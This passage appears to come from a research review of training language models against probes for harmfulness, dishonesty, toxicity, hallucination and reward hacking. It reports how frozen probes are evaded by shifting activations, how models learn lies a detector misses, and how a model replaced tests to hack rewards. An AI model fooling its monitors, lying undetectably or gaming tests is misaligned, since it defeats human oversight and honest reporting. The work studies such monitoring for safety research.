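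They first fitted a linear probe to layer 19 with 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses. The probe gives each token a score z = w·h + b, where h is the activation, and a positive score means "harmful". In each of up to 50 training steps, the model wrote responses to eight harmful and eight ordinary requests. The loss was

L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β KL(p_original ‖ p)

The first term is a hinge loss, which is zero when a token's score is −1 or lower and rises linearly above that. The second term keeps the model's predictions on a separate set of ordinary requests close to the original model's. Training changed only a small set of added weights.

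The researchers either froze the probe or refitted it after every step by running the same labelled responses through the current model and training the probe further on the new activations. They also tried sixteen nonlinear probes in place of one linear probe, counting a token as harmful if any of them gave it a positive score.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the model kept answering harmful requests. The table shows the average harmfulness of responses to 40 requests not used in training. An automatic grader scored them from 0 to 1. The last two rows are for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and uses no probe.

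| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One refitted probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Sixteen frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sixteen refitted probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DPO with 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| DPO with 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.59 |

For each probe method, the researchers picked the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its average score on three general benchmarks. In a separate comparison on Mistral, every method learned from the same pairs. DPO matched the refitted probes' balance of safety and general ability only when it trained on 5,000 pairs.

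The refitted probes also helped against an attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. Mistral scored 0.01 and Llama 0.07 with sixteen refitted probes, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 with DPO on 750 pairs. DPO did best on Llama under a second attack, which adds an optimized string of tokens to the request. But that attack lowered the untrained Llama model's score from 0.76 to 0.34, so it was a poor test of Llama's safety. The researchers did not try attacks designed to defeat this kind of training.

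### Why the frozen probes failed

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers traced the failure to a simple shift in the activations. The derivative of the hinge loss with respect to an activation is w for every token that scores above −1, whatever the token is about. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving all activations in the direction −w.

If harmful text scores +2 and harmless text −2, subtracting 4 from every score gives −2 and −6. The loss is then zero, and the frozen probe classifies everything as harmless. But the two kinds of text still score 4 points apart, and later layers can adjust to the shift, so the model can behave as it did before.

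Refitting the probe blocks this solution because the labelled responses pass through the same shifted network. Their scores also become −2 and −6, and the new probe's boundary falls between them. Over the whole run, the refitted probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, so it could end up almost unrelated to the first probe's direction.

### What the refitted probes taught the models

The probe loss penalized harmful activations but set no target for what the model should write instead. At most 1% of the selected models' responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" in cooking is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses seemed to comply but contained only placeholders. A large share, particularly from Mistral, were broken text. The harmfulness scores were therefore low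 partly because some models could no longer write coherently about such requests. The models refused at most 6% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they did not become overcautious in general.

The improvement was also easy to undo. The researchers took the Llama model trained against sixteen refitted probes and fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations. Its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83, according to a slightly different version of the grader. The original Llama 3, with its usual safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

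They trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B for honesty in much the same way, using probes on layers 20 to 35 and labelled examples of honest and dishonest responses. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly. One prompt called for an article proving that the T. rex never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained one pointed out that the fossil evidence is overwhelming.

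The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one refitted linear probe per layer, 70% with sixteen nonlinear probes and 75% with several linear ones. The responses stayed coherent, so this improvement is more convincing than the one in harmfulness. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its score on the same 100 prompts. The honesty results also cover only refitted probes, so they don't show whether frozen ones would have failed here too.

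### Whether refitting made the models harder to read

Refitting could also succeed for a worse reason. Training might erase the difference between harmful and harmless text from the activations, so that no refitted probe could find it. Nanda has a similar worry about repeated refitting.

To check, the Zurich and Tübingen researchers fitted new linear probes after training. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

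| Model and property | Before training | After one refitted probe | After sixteen refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The properties stayed almost as readable as before, even after training against nonlinear probes. This is good evidence that a few dozen refits need not destroy a model's readability, but weaker evidence about long training runs, which are Nanda's main concern. In one variant, the researchers replaced the probe after each step with a new one fitted from scratch. Some later layers became harder to read, although the best layer still gave an AUC of at least 0.84.

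The new probes in the table also read labelled responses from a dataset, rather than lies or harmful answers that the trained model chose to write. On the MASK prompts, where models lie under pressure, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUC of only 0.73 before the model's training and 0.72 or 0.69 afterwards. The model's training barely reduced the probe's performance, but the probe wasn't a dependable lie detector to begin with.

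Refitting mattered much less under indirect pressure. Taufeeque and colleagues periodically refitted probes during reinforcement learning and found it made no substantial difference to how honest the models became. This is what one would expect if policy-gradient training doesn't push activations away from the probe.

### Choosing between responses with a probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried both direct pressure and a gentler method on the same small model, Gemma 3 1B. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 toxic online comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. They wanted the model to learn from the comments without becoming toxic.

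In the gentler method, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Wehner and Fritz used the probe to select the least and most toxic of the five, then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. The probe affected the labels, but no gradient passed through it. For comparison, they also selected pairs with an ordinary text classifier.

After each kind of training, the researchers tested held-out probes, which they had fitted before training but not used in it, and fresh probes, which they fitted to the trained model.

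| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, with one frozen probe in the loss | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| DPO, pairs picked by a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs picked by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs picked by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

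The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the prompts. Putting the probe in the loss barely helped, lowering the rate from 38% to 35%, a difference of three responses out of 100. In further tests with ten probes, increasing the weight of the penalty up to a thousandfold did not reliably help either. DPO reduced toxicity whether the probe or the classifier was used to pick the pairs.

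Probes worked worst after training with the text classifier, even though that classifier never used the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when a probe picks the pairs, the model benefits from keeping the features that distinguish them. Another possibility is that the text classifier removed the most blatant toxicity and left milder cases that are harder to detect. Both explanations are uncertain, because Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy. Still, the result shows that leaving probes out of training doesn't guarantee they will keep working.

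The probes also show how loosely training determines the form of an activation. Ten probes trained on different samples of the same data to detect toxicity had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Many directions in the same layer detected toxicity about equally well.

### Lie detectors and the lies they miss

Toxicity is easy to see in a response, but Cundy and Gleave studied lies that a person might miss in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a bug, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one says all is well.

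The researchers fitted a linear lie detector to a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using true labels for 5% of the data. They then used it to help label the rest. A truthful reply earned 1 point, a lie the detector caught earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2. These scores represent the preferences of people who like a pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

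2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying indiscriminately earns more on average than the 1 point for the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. A detector that catches 60% of lies should therefore make indiscriminate lying a bad strategy. But when Cundy and Gleave trained the model by reinforcement learning, it lied in more than 85% of its replies whenever the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset. The model had learned to tell mostly lies that the detector missed.

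With more sensitive detectors, the same training produced mostly honest models. In one run where the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the model's replies were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave think such a detector misses too few lies for the reward model, which learns to predict the labels, to learn the pattern.

Models trained with DPO were much less sensitive to the detector's quality, and produced deceptive replies less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many replies, and training reinforces the ones that earn high rewards. DPO uses a fixed pair of replies for each prompt, so the model has far less opportunity to learn what the detector misses.

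The detector always read the original model's activations, so the trained model could fool it only by writing different text. The detector was still somewhat useful, because many of the lies scored below the cutoff used in training but well above honest replies. A lower cutoff would have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms.

### Scoring on a frozen copy

Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations also applies its reward probes to a frozen copy of the model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Two probes flag factual claims that are probably false. The model is then given each flagged claim again in a separate context and has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction has dealt with the error, and their score becomes part of the reward.

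The researchers fitted all four probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked facts with web search. They multiplied the probe's score by two others, one for readability and one for staying on topic, so a response that fooled the probe with unreadable text would get a low combined score.

After 360 steps of training, the model made 58% fewer false claims than the original when it ran together with the probes and the probes chose the best of 32 attempts at each repair. This figure has three parts:

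- The trained model made fewer false claims even without the probes, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
- Showing the model its own retractions and corrections as it wrote made the rest of the text more accurate, for another 35 points.
- The retractions and corrections themselves dealt with false claims, for the last 13 points.

Using the same probes and inserted corrections with the original model gave a reduction of about 31%. So a large part of the 58% reduction comes from using probes while the model writes, not from training on them.

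Prasad and colleagues tested whether training had damaged the reward probes. When they used the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's to choose the best of 32 retractions and corrections, the success rate was essentially the same. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, 63.4 per response compared with 63.6, so the reduction in errors did not come from making fewer claims.

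Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If Gemini wrongly accepts a claim, the mistake affects training and evaluation in the same way. The researchers checked a sample by hand to guard against this. They conclude that evading the probes was harder here than learning the intended behaviour, but that this could change with more training.

### An inaccurate probe that stopped cheating

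*Steering RL Training* tested a probe without a frozen copy. It trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let the model replace the tests with its own. The model could then earn a reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Before this training, the model almost never tried to do this, but after ordinary reinforcement learning it hacked the reward on about 79% of problems.

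The researchers then fitted a probe to the original model's activations and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe flagged a response. No gradient passed through the probe. All three runs ended with no reward hacking, although the probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training.

The probe even did better than a monitor whose verdicts were correct except for a random 10%. With that monitor, the model learned to hack the reward in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect an early stage of the behaviour. Accuracy also counts both missed hacks and false alarms, so a probe with 80% accuracy could still flag every hack if all its errors were honest solutions flagged by mistake.

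Leaving flagged responses out of training was less reliable than penalizing them. Even with a perfect monitor, reward hacking rose slightly to 0.9%, perhaps because the model was still rewarded for related behavior, such as solving the problem correctly but also rewriting the tests.

### Drift when no probe is involved

Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes can stop working even when training never uses them. They used reinforcement learning to train models to write short Python functions. The prompt showed the test that would score the code, and because of a penalty on length, writing the expected answer into the function earned more reward than solving the problem.

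Before this training, probes for deception in general had an AUC of about 0.99. Afterwards, their AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66, roughly what guessing would achieve. But a new probe trained on labelled solutions to this task had an AUC of 1.00. Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase the drift.

A change of direction can't be the whole explanation, because general deception probes fitted after training did badly too. The models apparently no longer represented this shortcut as deception. When asked about it, they also called it acceptable more often, in 45–65% of answers, up from 10–40%. The fresh probe could still get its perfect score because a function with the answer written into it looks different from a real solution, and a probe can tell them apart even if the model represents neither as dishonest.

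One would expect this kind of change if the loss leaves activations undetermined. The reward depended only on the code, so it did not require the model to keep representing the shortcut as a lie.

Drift isn't always so severe. Belrose and colleagues' lens for LLaMA worked almost as well on the chat model Vicuna. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe on the original model to detect whether it could derive the answer to a question, then kept the probe frozen while the model went through reinforcement learning. In ten runs that ended with the model bluffing, the probe still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.

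But the frozen probe's cutoff no longer worked. A positive score was supposed to mean that the answer was derivable, but after training, average scores ranged from +2 to +13 for underivable questions and from +22 to +27 for derivable ones. By the original cutoff, the model appeared to regard the typical question of either kind as answerable. The frozen harmfulness probes failed similarly, although that training used no probe. A high AUC shows that the information is still there, but finding the right cutoff may require new labelled examples.

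### Conditions that favoured honest models

In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, a larger penalty on the probe's reading made training more likely to produce an honest model rather than one that evaded the probe, because detected deception was penalized more heavily. A stronger KL penalty also helped. When both penalties were large enough, the honest models passed the tests as often as models trained without an incentive to cheat. This held for all four models they studied.

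Cundy and Gleave found that the strength of the KL penalty mattered much more with a lie detector that caught about 70% of lies than with one that caught about 90%. With the less accurate detector, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but under a weak penalty about 90% of replies were undetected lies.

A modest change can matter so much because the best model under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally tells the truth 99% of the time and an undetectable lie 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the truth and 2 for the lie. The best model then lies about 7% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

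This protection depends on the original model being honest. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers began with models that complied with harmful requests, so keeping answers to those requests close to the original would have preserved the compliance. They applied the KL term only to ordinary requests. That helped to keep the models' general abilities but did not constrain responses to harmful requests, which may be why so many of those responses became incoherent.

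The experiments also differ in how easily the model could find an acceptable alternative. A model that has made a doubtful claim can usually retract it, and Prasad and colleagues rewarded retractions. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a successful lie always received a higher reward than the truth, so the model would learn to be honest only if it failed to find such lies or if the KL penalty kept it from adopting them.

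For programming, the acceptable alternative to reward hacking is to solve the problem, which a small model often can't do. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that including easier problems in training could reduce reward hacking. It also presents better monitors for two other tasks: medical conversations, where the model could earn rewards through flattery, and biographies, where it could earn them by making things up. These monitors cut reward hacking from 70–100% to zero.
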